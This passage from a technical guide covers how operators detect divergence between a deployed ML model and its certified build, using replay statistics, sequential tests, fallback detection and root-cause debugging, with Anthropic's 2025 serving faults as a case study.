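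For the two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. For the image classifier ResNet-152, the differences and bounds were similar in size. To test whether looser limits matter, Yao and colleagues wrote an attack that alters a model's intermediate values to change its answer while staying within the limits. With the measured limits, the attack failed in all 1,250 attempts on each model. With the square-root bound, it succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B, depending on how far the target token was from being chosen. With the worst-case bound, it succeeded in up to 59% of attempts on BERT-large. A limit that an honest result can never exceed is therefore too loose to protect the answer, but it needs no calibration data and can still be used to reject gross changes such as a swapped model.

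The measured limits raised no false alarms in 1,000 correct runs per model, even without the safety factor. That result is still compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, or 30 false alarms a day for an operator who checks 10,000 requests a day. The safety factor of 3 is a judgement that allows for inputs and hardware outside the calibration. Some allowance is necessary because a correct result is most likely to exceed a limit at the extremes, where 50 inputs provide the least information. Yao and colleagues showed that their estimates were stable at the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles. They also worked in 32-bit arithmetic with deterministic software settings, which reduced speed by 0.3%. An engineer who serves a model in bfloat16 or 8 bits would have to measure everything again.

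Unlike a count of flips, limits for each operation show where two runs diverge. In TAO, the two sides split the model into sections, find the first one whose outputs exceed the limits, and split that one again. By halving each time, they reach a single operation in 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger's recomputation takes 0.4 to 1.2 times as much compute as running the model once.

### Finding no difference does not prove equality

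Suppose an engineer replays 3,000 inputs and finds no flips. If the true flip rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, but can't say that it is zero. In general, to rule out a rate of $\alpha$ with an error probability of $\delta$, the engineer needs

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

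inputs without a flip. Wang and colleagues use the same formula to decide how many hidden values a checker has to sample. At 95% confidence it reduces to three divided by the rate, so ruling out one flip in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean inputs.

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two versions are equal, and the result is "no significant difference" unless the data contradict that assumption. Small samples seldom do, so a supplier can improve its chance of passing by running fewer inputs. An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as a margin agreed in advance, so the supplier has to collect enough data to reject it. The supplier passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin, which gives an error rate of 5% on each side. A *non-inferiority test* works the same way but covers only harmful differences,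 so it doesn't penalize a version that has improved.

In the earlier comparison, the build lost 150 right answers and gained 120 out of 10,000, and McNemar's test could not show that accuracy had fallen. The 90% interval for the loss runs from 0.03 to 0.57 percentage points. If the agreed margin is half a point, the build also fails the non-inferiority test, because a loss of 0.57 points is plausible. With four times as many inputs and the same rates, the interval is 0.17 to 0.44 points. The engineer can now show both that accuracy has fallen and that the loss is within the agreed margin.

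*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test for optimized language models. The test detected an accuracy drop of 0.79% in a model with a quantized attention cache, with a p-value of 0.00002. This is strong evidence that the model got worse, but an operator who can accept a loss of one point needs the upper end of the confidence interval for the drop, which the p-value doesn't provide.

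In a replay, both versions answer the same questions, so the difficulty of each question cancels out. Sample-size calculators often assume that the versions answered different questions, so they overestimate how many inputs a replay needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares paired and unpaired calculations for 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired test needed more questions for every pair, with a median of 2.15 times as many and a range of 1.3 to 5.4 times. The difference grows as the models become more alike. In the example with 270 changed results out of 10,000, an unpaired test would need nearly seven times as many inputs as a paired one.

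### Tokens that flip together

The Poisson calculation assumes that flips are independent. This is usually roughly true for separate requests. It is false for tokens within an answer, because one long answer in an unusual language or with a damaged cache can contain dozens of flips.

The *design effect* is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of a total. For answers of $m$ tokens with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two tokens in the same answer, it is $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If 10,000 tokens come from 20 answers of 500 tokens each and $\rho$ is only 0.01, the design effect is about 6, so the sample is equivalent to about 1,700 independent tokens. With 500 answers of 20 tokens each, the design effect would be about 1.2 and the sample would be equivalent to about 8,400 independent tokens.

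Ignoring this clustering makes the false alarm rate much higher than the engineer intended. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for clustered events, then with 10 expected flips and a design effect of 6, an alarm set at 19 flips fires on roughly 13% of checks of a correctly deployed model instead of 0.7%. It is better to treat each answer as one unit. The engineer can build the baseline by drawing whole answers at random from the approved runs, computing the score for each batch, and setting the limit from those scores.

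Karvonen and colleagues based their token counts for detecting faults on batches of tokens drawn at random from about 2,000 answers. A real batch of 1,000 tokens may consist of two long answers, and it will then carry less information than one of theirs. An operator should spread the same number of tokens over as many prompts as possible.

### Many subgroups at once

If an operator checks 20 languages separately, each with a false alarm rate of 0.7%, about 13% of rounds will produce at least one false alarm, assuming the languages are independent. With daily rounds, that is nearly 50 days a year. The hourly monitoring of 189 services would have produced more than half a million readings in four months, and at the same rate nearly 4,000 of them would have been false alarms.

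The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the total false alarm rate by the number of tests, so each language gets 0.035%. It is valid even if the results for different languages are related. With 500 inputs per language and a baseline of 0.1%, the expected number of flips is 0.5, and the correction raises the alarm threshold for one language only from 4 flips to 5.

The small sample is the more serious limitation. An alarm set at 5 flips in 500 inputs detects a 2% flip rate about 97% of the time, but a 1% rate, ten times the baseline, only 56% of the time. If a language matters enough to have its own limit, the operator should collect more inputs in that language than a random sample of traffic would provide.

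The operator can divide the total false alarm rate unequally among the groups. For a safety filter, the operator might assign half of it to dangerous requests and split the rest among the other groups. Each score also counts as a separate test. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several detectors in parallel, each suited to a different kind of fault, but five detectors that each have a 1% false alarm rate can together raise false alarms in up to 5% of checks. The operator should choose the groups and scores before looking at the results, because with enough ways to divide the data, some group will look bad by chance.

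### Repeated checks over time

Checking more often increases the number of false alarms in the same way. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of monitoring language-model evaluations, included a method that it calls the industry standard, which repeats an ordinary test on a rolling window after every new observation, each time at the 5% level. When nothing had changed, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other. When there was a change, some of its apparent successes were also false alarms, because they came before the change.

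A *sequential test* lets the operator check the result after every input without this problem. It keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. Suppose the baseline flip rate is 0.1% and the operator wants to detect a rate of 0.3%. A flip is three times as likely at the higher rate, so each flip multiplies the evidence by 3. An input without a flip is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998. If the flip rate stays at 0.1% or lower, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the test runs. If the rate is 0.3% from the start, the evidence reaches 100 after about 4,000 inputs on average.

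In *Who Drifted*, a test of this type raised false alarms in 3% of the unchanged runs. It detected 97% of the changes on one dataset and between 83% and 100% on the other, depending on the change.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a version that doesn't require guessing a single value for the higher rate. It averages the evidence over many possible failure rates, evenly spaced between the reference rate and 100%. Even spacing puts only about 1% of the weight on rates below 1%, so for rare flips an operator should give the low rates more weight. The operator should register the upper end of the baseline's confidence interval as the reference rate, because the reference rate has to be at least as high as a correct system's true rate.

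The false alarm guarantee requires that the chance of a flip never exceed the reference rate, regardless of earlier results, but the inputs don't have to be independent. Counting individual tokens breaks the rate requirement, because one flip makes others nearby in the same answer more likely. The test should therefore count answers that contain a flip.

A plain sequential test reacts slowly to a fault that appears late. After 100,000 inputs without a fault, the evidence in the example has typically shrunk to about $10^{-39}$. If a fault then raises the rate to 0.3%, it takes more than 70,000 further inputs for the evidence to reach 100. The usual solution, called CUSUM, resets the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This makes false alarms inevitable eventually, but the average number of inputs between them is at least the limit. With a limit of 3.65 million and 10,000 inputs a day,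 false alarms occur at most once a year on average, and the test detects a rate of 0.3% after about 12,000 inputs.

Repeating the check after an alarm until it passes defeats its purpose. An operator who wants a second check to confirm the first should set that rule beforehand and use new inputs for the second check. Requiring two alarms at a threshold of 19 flips cuts the false alarm rate from 0.7% to 0.005%. Detection of a 0.3% flip rate falls only from 99% to 97%, but detection of a 0.2% flip rate falls from 62% to 38%.

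### Slow drift after each release

An operator who replaces the reference after each release may never notice a gradual decline. If the threshold allows each release to differ from the previous one on up to 0.3% of answers, the tenth release after the original can differ from it on up to 3%, even though every release passed its check.

Medical researchers call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. It can happen in drug trials because each new treatment may only have to be nearly as good as the last one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) uses simulations to study bio-creep in software that a manufacturer keeps updating. It occurred regularly under simple approval policies that did not limit the overall error rate. Two policies that limited the error rate controlled the decline and still approved most of the useful changes. Chance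 makes the decline worse than the margin alone suggests, because some versions that are worse than the margin allows will pass a test by luck and become the standard for the next version.

The remedy is to keep the certified model as a second, permanent reference. Every day, the operator compares production with the current approved build, using a tight statistical limit. Before releasing a new approved build, the operator compares it with the certified model, using the limit for harm. This fixes the total allowed divergence, for example at 0.3%, however many releases there are. When the operator deliberately replaces the model, the new model needs its own approval tests and becomes the certified reference.

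A monitor that keeps updating its baseline has the same weakness on a shorter timescale. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses a running average of the last 100 readings, which covers about four days at one reading an hour. Such a monitor detects sudden changes well, but gradual degradation over several months will raise the limit meant to detect it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem, that a fixed baseline may not suit systems that learn or face changing inputs. Replay largely avoids this conflict because the certified model can process today's inputs as easily as last year's.

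### When to allow no difference at all

The right limit is zero wherever the approved build gives bitwise identical outputs in every approved configuration. Examples are the 8-bit image classifiers on ARM processors and a language model that runs with batch-invariant kernels on fixed hardware and software.

Exact checks also need very few inputs to detect a fault that changes most outputs. A single input would have exposed the change of execution provider that altered all 1,000 outputs of a 32-bit classifier. A fault that affects one input in a thousand still takes about 3,000 inputs to find with 95% confidence.

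The engineer can require an exact match only for the part of the computation that is exact. In Chen's language models, two kernels produced the same integer sums, but their results differed after rescaling. If the software makes the sums available, the engineer can require them to be identical and allow a tolerance for the final logits. Requiring identical text from two such kernels would raise an alarm on nearly every prompt.

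Zero tolerance also suits a short list of named critical cases, such as 200 dangerous requests that a safety filter must block. If the deployed filter allows even one of them, the release stops, whatever the overall flip rate.

The list works only if the approved build passes every case comfortably. If each of the 200 requests has a 0.1% chance of flipping through harmless variation, a daily check will fail about 18% of the time, and the team will soon ignore it. The engineer should therefore run each case many times in every approved configuration and look at its margin. If a dangerous request is a near-tie, the engineer should change the filter, for instance by blocking requests at a lower score, rather than loosen the rule. If the service samples its answers at random, one pass per case is weak evidence, and it takes 300 runs without a failure to show that a case fails less than 1% of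 the time.

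## Finding silent fallback and other causes of an alarm

An alarm shows that production's outputs differ from the approved build's by more than harmless variation can explain, but it doesn't show why. One possible cause is silent fallback, in which execution moves to another accelerator, provider or kernel without showing the operator an error. The operator also has to look for fallbacks in other ways, because some don't change the outputs and so never raise an alarm.

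### How execution moves without an error

A provider can fail to load without causing an error. In their ARM study, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra installed version 1.25 of ONNX Runtime, a common program for running models, from Python's public package index. They requested the XNNPACK provider for MobileNetV2 and another image classifier. ONNX Runtime accepted the request without an error, but the record of every run listed the default CPU provider. They had compared the CPU with itself and could easily have reported that two providers agreed, so they excluded the results. A different build did contain a working XNNPACK provider, but it visibly crashed on their three older computers, whose processors lack an instruction it needs.

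Software updates can cause the same problem. According to ONNX Runtime's *CUDA Execution Provider*, a build for version 8 of Nvidia's cuDNN library doesn't work with version 9. PyTorch moved to version 9 in release 2.4, and ONNX Runtime can load the copy that PyTorch installed. Updating PyTorch may therefore break the GPU provider of another program on the same server. If that program lists the CPU as its second choice, it may then run on the CPU with only a warning in the log.

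A provider can also load correctly but run only part of the model. *ExecuTorch* (Nachin, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Meta that runs PyTorch models on phones and other devices. Before deployment, the framework divides each model into sections that the accelerator supports and operations that run on the CPU. One image classifier, a vision transformer, had 72 unsupported operations, mostly small steps in handling the attention mask. These split the rest of the model into 25 GPU sections. The CPU operations took about 29% of the running time, and copying data between the processors took another 5–6%.

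Nachin and colleagues also timed three frameworks on a Samsung phone with an NPU. LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite) and ONNX Runtime ran only a limited part of each model on the NPU and left most of the work on the CPU. The table shows the average time per image for an 8-bit ViT.

| Framework | CPU requested | NPU requested |
|---|---|---|
| ExecuTorch | 65 ms | 3.8 ms |
| LiteRT | 116 ms | 91 ms |
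| ONNX Runtime | 84 ms | 176 ms |

With ONNX Runtime, requesting the NPU doubled the running time. These tests measured speed and did not compare the models' answers.

Models whose computation depends on the input are especially likely to fall back. An object detector, for example, finds a different number of objects in each image, while accelerators usually expect fixed sizes. *Parallax* (Tang, Dai and Chauhan, 2025) reports that TensorFlow Lite often runs such a model entirely on the CPU, and that ONNX Runtime and ExecuTorch may reject it or accelerate only part of it. Some fallback is deliberate, because sending small jobs to an accelerator wastes time. Tang and colleagues' scheduler keeps a section of the model on the CPU unless it has at least three operations and at least a billion multiply-and-add steps. If a new release of such a scheduler used different limits, operations would move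 between processors even on the same phone with the same model.

The runtime can lower precision even when it stays on the requested chip. On recent Nvidia GPUs, ONNX Runtime by default lets 32-bit models use a mode called TF32 for some matrix multiplications and convolutions. The GPU then keeps 10 bits of each input's mantissa instead of 23, so a weight of 0.537 becomes about 0.5371. Engineers can turn this off in version 1.18 and later. If the approval tests ran on a CPU and a later replay runs the certified model on a GPU with default settings, the reference no longer uses the same arithmetic as it did in the approval tests.

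Kernels can change too, because many programs choose them when they load the model or first run it. By default, ONNX Runtime times the available convolution algorithms and picks one. Versions before 1.14 limited the working memory for this to 32 MB, which could rule out the fastest algorithm, and later versions removed the limit. Updating ONNX Runtime can therefore change the kernel even if the model and settings stay the same.

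Finally, a router can send a request to servers with a different configuration. An engineer who inspects only the correct servers will find nothing wrong.

### Silent errors on Huawei's Ascend accelerators

Changing the accelerator can corrupt outputs even when nothing falls back to the CPU. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two large models on a machine with 16 Huawei Ascend 910 accelerators. Missing features usually caused crashes, and Yu had to apply twelve patches to the software that connects vLLM to the accelerators.

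Other faults produced no error. One model was so large that Yu had to split it into two stages on different accelerators. At the boundary, the software merged several parallel streams of internal values into one and copied the result back into all of them, so the streams became identical and the model continued with corrupted values. The fault had gone unnoticed because the existing text-only deployment used a single stage. The platform also silently overrode some quantization settings for speculative decoding.

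Yu warns that a server can start normally and still give broken answers, because the warm-up runs different code from real requests. A health check that only confirms the server responds therefore does not test the model. Yu's monitoring program checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure. This kept the service available, but a restart can load different kernels and remove the evidence, so an operator who does the same should save the logs first.

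Yu recommends comparing a new accelerator with a trusted implementation layer by layer, because many of the hardest faults were silent numerical errors. The evidence that the finished deployment was correct is weaker, because it consists of benchmark scores that matched or exceeded the reference's, and a deployment can match the reference's score while answering some questions differently. The study is also one engineer's account of a single machine.

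### Telemetry, hashes and timing

The most direct evidence of fallback is a record of what ran. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra recommend reading the provider from each run's telemetry, because ONNX Runtime's list for a session can include a provider that runs no operations. For a model split between processors, the operator also needs the number of operations on each processor. ExecuTorch can log every kernel and every call to an accelerator, so an engineer could notice that a model approved with 25 GPU sections now has 26.

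A service can also refuse to start after a fallback. A start-up script loads the model, runs a stored input, reads the provider and kernels from the log, and lets the service accept traffic only if they are on the approved list. The service still has to check later requests, because an input of unusual size may cause a fallback after start-up. Refusing to start reduces availability. Yu asks suppliers to replace crashes with graceful fallbacks or clear errors. For an approved model, a clear error is safer unless someone has also tested the fallback configuration. An operator who must avoid outages should have the CPU configuration approved in advance and measure its baseline.

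To find a server that behaves differently from its peers, the operator can send the same inputs to every server, hash the outputs and group the hashes by chip and provider. If nine servers of one type give the same hash and the tenth gives another, the tenth is probably running something else. This works only for repeatable configurations. Comparing labels is much less sensitive, since changing the provider in the ARM study did not change any of the 32-bit classifier's labels.

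The 8-bit version of that classifier produced bitwise identical outputs with both providers, so replay cannot reveal this fallback, however many inputs the operator uses, and only telemetry or timing can. On the same computer, the 8-bit model took 0.143 milliseconds per image with XNNPACK and 0.197 with the default provider, or 38% longer.

A fallback that leaves every answer unchanged can still make a robot react too late, drain a battery or overload a server. It may also affect answers later, for example if the next version of the model contains a floating-point layer. Replay could help detect such a fallback if it also ran a small 32-bit model with the same provider setting, because that model's hash depends on the provider. This would show whether the provider loads, but not whether it accepted every operation in the production model.

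The operator should compare production timings with a separate baseline, taken on the same device and in the same number format while telemetry confirmed where the model was running. One of the Raspberry Pi computers reached about 90 °C under sustained load, which made its running times vary. A slow run also doesn't prove fallback. In the tests by Nachin and colleagues, a 16-bit MobileNet V3 running entirely on the phone's GPU took 2.2 milliseconds, while an 8-bit version on the CPU took 0.5.

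### Anthropic's three faults in August 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's AI model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three overlapping faults in the serving system. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for answers of equal quality from all of them. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

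The first fault was in routing. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 began to go to servers configured for an upcoming feature, inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used the programming tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the router tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and completed the rollout on all three platforms by 18 September. Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers.

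The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of the TPU servers. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question could contain a Thai or Chinese word, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic does not report what share of requests this fault or the next one affected.

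The third fault came from an attempt to fix an older one. Claude computed its token probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations could then give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had noticed this at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove the cause and took the workaround out.

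The workaround had also masked a second bug. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the servers used a method called approximate top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong results on TPUs, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on CPUs.

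Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported similar problems, and then for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the bug there. It later switched to an exact method and ran more operations in 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of speed.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to a small group first. Its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the scores were noisy. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked random. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the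 load-balancing change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### Which replay would have caught each fault

None of the three faults changed the model's weights, so checking the file hash would not have detected them. A replay on a separate test machine would have missed the routing fault, because the requests would not have passed through the router. The table compares the two directions of replay. The verdicts are estimates, since Anthropic has not published such a test.

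| Fault | Recomputing users' recorded answers | Sending stored prompts to production |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | likely to catch it within days | may miss it if the test account stays on the correct servers |
| Tokens that make no sense | likely to catch it if the check counts extreme tokens | needs many prompts |
| Wrong candidates from top-k | likely to catch it if the reference samples correctly | may miss it if test batches differ from users' batches |

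Suppose a daily check for the routing fault recomputes 10,000 answers, flags about 10 because of harmless variation, and raises an alarm at 19 flags. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the sample contains about 80 answers from the wrong servers. If the check flags half of these, it will raise an alarm on the first day. If it flags only one in ten, the expected total is 18 flags and the alarm fires on about 44% of days, which still gives a 98% chance of at least one alarm within a week. On Vertex AI, the operator would have needed about 750,000 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one misrouted request. Checking the routing log against a simple rule, that no short request may go to a long-context server, would have found the fault on every platform without a replay.

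The second fault is hard to see in an average because it may affect only a few tokens. If the reference gives a Thai word a probability of one in a million, that token's cross-entropy score is 13.8, but it raises the average of a 500-token answer by less than 0.03. The check should therefore count tokens that score above a high limit, as the version of Token-DiFR for rare bugs does.

The reference can catch the third fault only if it doesn't share the bug. If it ran the same sampling code on the same chips, it could drop the same token and agree with production. A reference that samples on an ordinary processor would have avoided this. If the dropped token had a probability of 90%, the other tokens would share the remaining 10%, so any token production output instead would score at least 2.3.

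Resetting the baseline after the release, on the grounds that the new sampling code should cause some differences, would have made the bug part of the baseline along with the improvement.

### From the alarm to the cause

The quickest checks should come first, and each one makes the later ones more reliable.

1. Compare the input bytes that production and the reference received, then the tensors after preprocessing. A new prompt template or a different method of resizing images will show up here.
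2. Hash the model file that the server loaded.
3. Read the resolved provider, the kernels and the server for each affected request, and see whether the differences are concentrated in one group.
4. Repeat a request on the same server under the recorded conditions, including the batch.
5. Compare the two versions layer by layer.
6. Change one factor at a time until the difference disappears.

The first three steps only require reading records, and they often identify the cause. They also prevent wasted work, because comparing layers is uninformative if the two runs started from different inputs. In the fourth step, if the difference recurs every time, the engineer can study it. If it doesn't, the engineer should vary the batch size and the accompanying requests before concluding that it was chance.

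PyTorch's *Using the ExecuTorch Developer Tools for Numerical Debugging* shows how to compare layers. The engineer runs the original model and the deployed version on the same input and first compares the final outputs. If they differ by more than a small tolerance, a tool lists the mean squared difference after each group of operations, along with the line of source code that each operation came from. PyTorch suggests treating differences below 0.000001 as normally acceptable and focusing on those above 0.0001.

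In the tutorial's example, a ViT on XNNPACK, the tool sorts the differences by size and puts a late attention layer, number 59, at the top with 0.026. But the difference first exceeded 0.0001 at number 4, and much of the later difference may be the same error carried forward. Reading the list in execution order is therefore a better way to find the origin. Feeding both versions of a layer the same input, as Chen did with the two kernels, shows how much that layer contributes by itself. The fixed limits are also only a starting point, because they don't account for how much approved configurations differ.

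The tool treats each section handed to an accelerator as a single operation, so if the accelerator runs the whole model, the list has only one entry. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra worked around a similar problem by cutting their 12-layer classifier after each layer and running the shortened models. But cutting a model or logging its internal values can change how the software combines operations, and therefore which kernels run. The engineer should confirm that the original difference still appears with logging on. With a fault like Anthropic's top-k bug, the difference may disappear, and the engineer then has to leave the program intact and compare complete runs that differ in one setting.

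The ARM study is a good example of changing one factor. With the 32-bit classifier, the two providers' outputs differed from the first convolution onwards. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra then rounded only the network's input to 8-bit steps. The outputs of the first convolution then matched exactly, but the difference reappeared at the second, whose input was still unrounded. When they used the full 8-bit version, which rounds before every convolution, the difference vanished. Restoring the original setting afterwards is a useful way to confirm the cause, because the difference should come back.

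Some searches end without a cause, as Anthropic's did on Sonnet 4. The operator still has to decide what to do with the service.

### Seven checks for two kernels

If the evidence points to a kernel change in an 8-bit language model, Chen's procedure is a way to test whether one kernel can replace another. It follows the computation from the integers that enter a layer to the tokens the model produces.

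| Check | Requirement | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same inputs | both kernels receive identical integers and scales | the comparison involves more than the kernel |
| No overflow | 16,256 times the number of products in a sum is below 2³¹ | sums may be wrong, so the later checks can't locate a fault |
| Exact conversion | no observed sum exceeds 2²⁴ (16,777,216) in size | some sums may be rounded before scaling |
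| Same sums | the integer sums are bitwise identical | a defect in the integer arithmetic |
| Power-of-two scales | outputs are bitwise identical when every scale is a power of two | a defect in scaling or rounding, if the earlier conditions hold |
| Real scales | outputs differ by at most one bfloat16 step | lower precision or extra rounding inside a kernel |
| Token risk | small margins predict flips on the intended workload | margins need recalibrating before anyone relies on them |

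The figure 16,256 is 127 × 128, the largest product possible in Chen's models. The longest sums in those models had 12,288 products, so none could exceed about 200 million, less than a tenth of the overflow limit. The third check's limit comes from 32-bit floating point, which can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. The largest sum Chen observed in the smaller model was 2,374,517. The result of this check depends on the inputs, so a different workload could produce larger sums.

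The first five checks have a definite answer, while the last two involve tolerances that the operator has to set for each workload.

Chen acknowledges that nobody has tried the checks on a deliberately faulty kernel, so it is unknown whether they can find faults. An engineer could make such a kernel, for example by adding an extra rounding step, and see which checks fail. The layer tests processed 512 tokens at a time, so they don't cover the one-token steps of ordinary generation. Chen's scripts cover one pair of kernels and would have to be adapted for any other pair.

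### Reroute, roll back, accept or seek approval again

The operator can protect users before knowing the cause. If the differences come from one group of servers, the quickest response is to send requests to the others, provided they have enough capacity. Users whose sessions are tied to the faulty group have to move as well. Keeping one affected server running without traffic helps the operator find the cause, because the fault may disappear if a restart leads to different kernels.

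Rolling back is appropriate when a difference appeared after a recent change. An operator can do this on suspicion alone, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4. The older configuration must still be an approved one, and a replay should confirm that the outputs have returned to its baseline. A later repair is also a change. Anthropic notes that its exact top-k method may include slightly different tokens near the sampling cut-off, so even the corrected system would need a new baseline.

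An operator can accept a difference if its cause is known and its upper bound is below the limit for harm. The record should name the person who accepted it, the reason, the measured flips, the configurations it covers and a date for review. The new configuration should enter the baseline only after this is recorded. Accepting a small difference without an explanation is risky because it can grow. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests for more than three weeks, until an unrelated change raised the share to as much as 16%.

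The operator has to seek new approval if the difference exceeds the limit for harm and the approved configuration is no longer available, for instance because the supplier has withdrawn a chip or a driver. It also has to do so if the new configuration falls outside the original approval, even if the measured difference is small. Until it has new approval, the operator should serve requests only from configurations that are still approved, or suspend the service if there are none.
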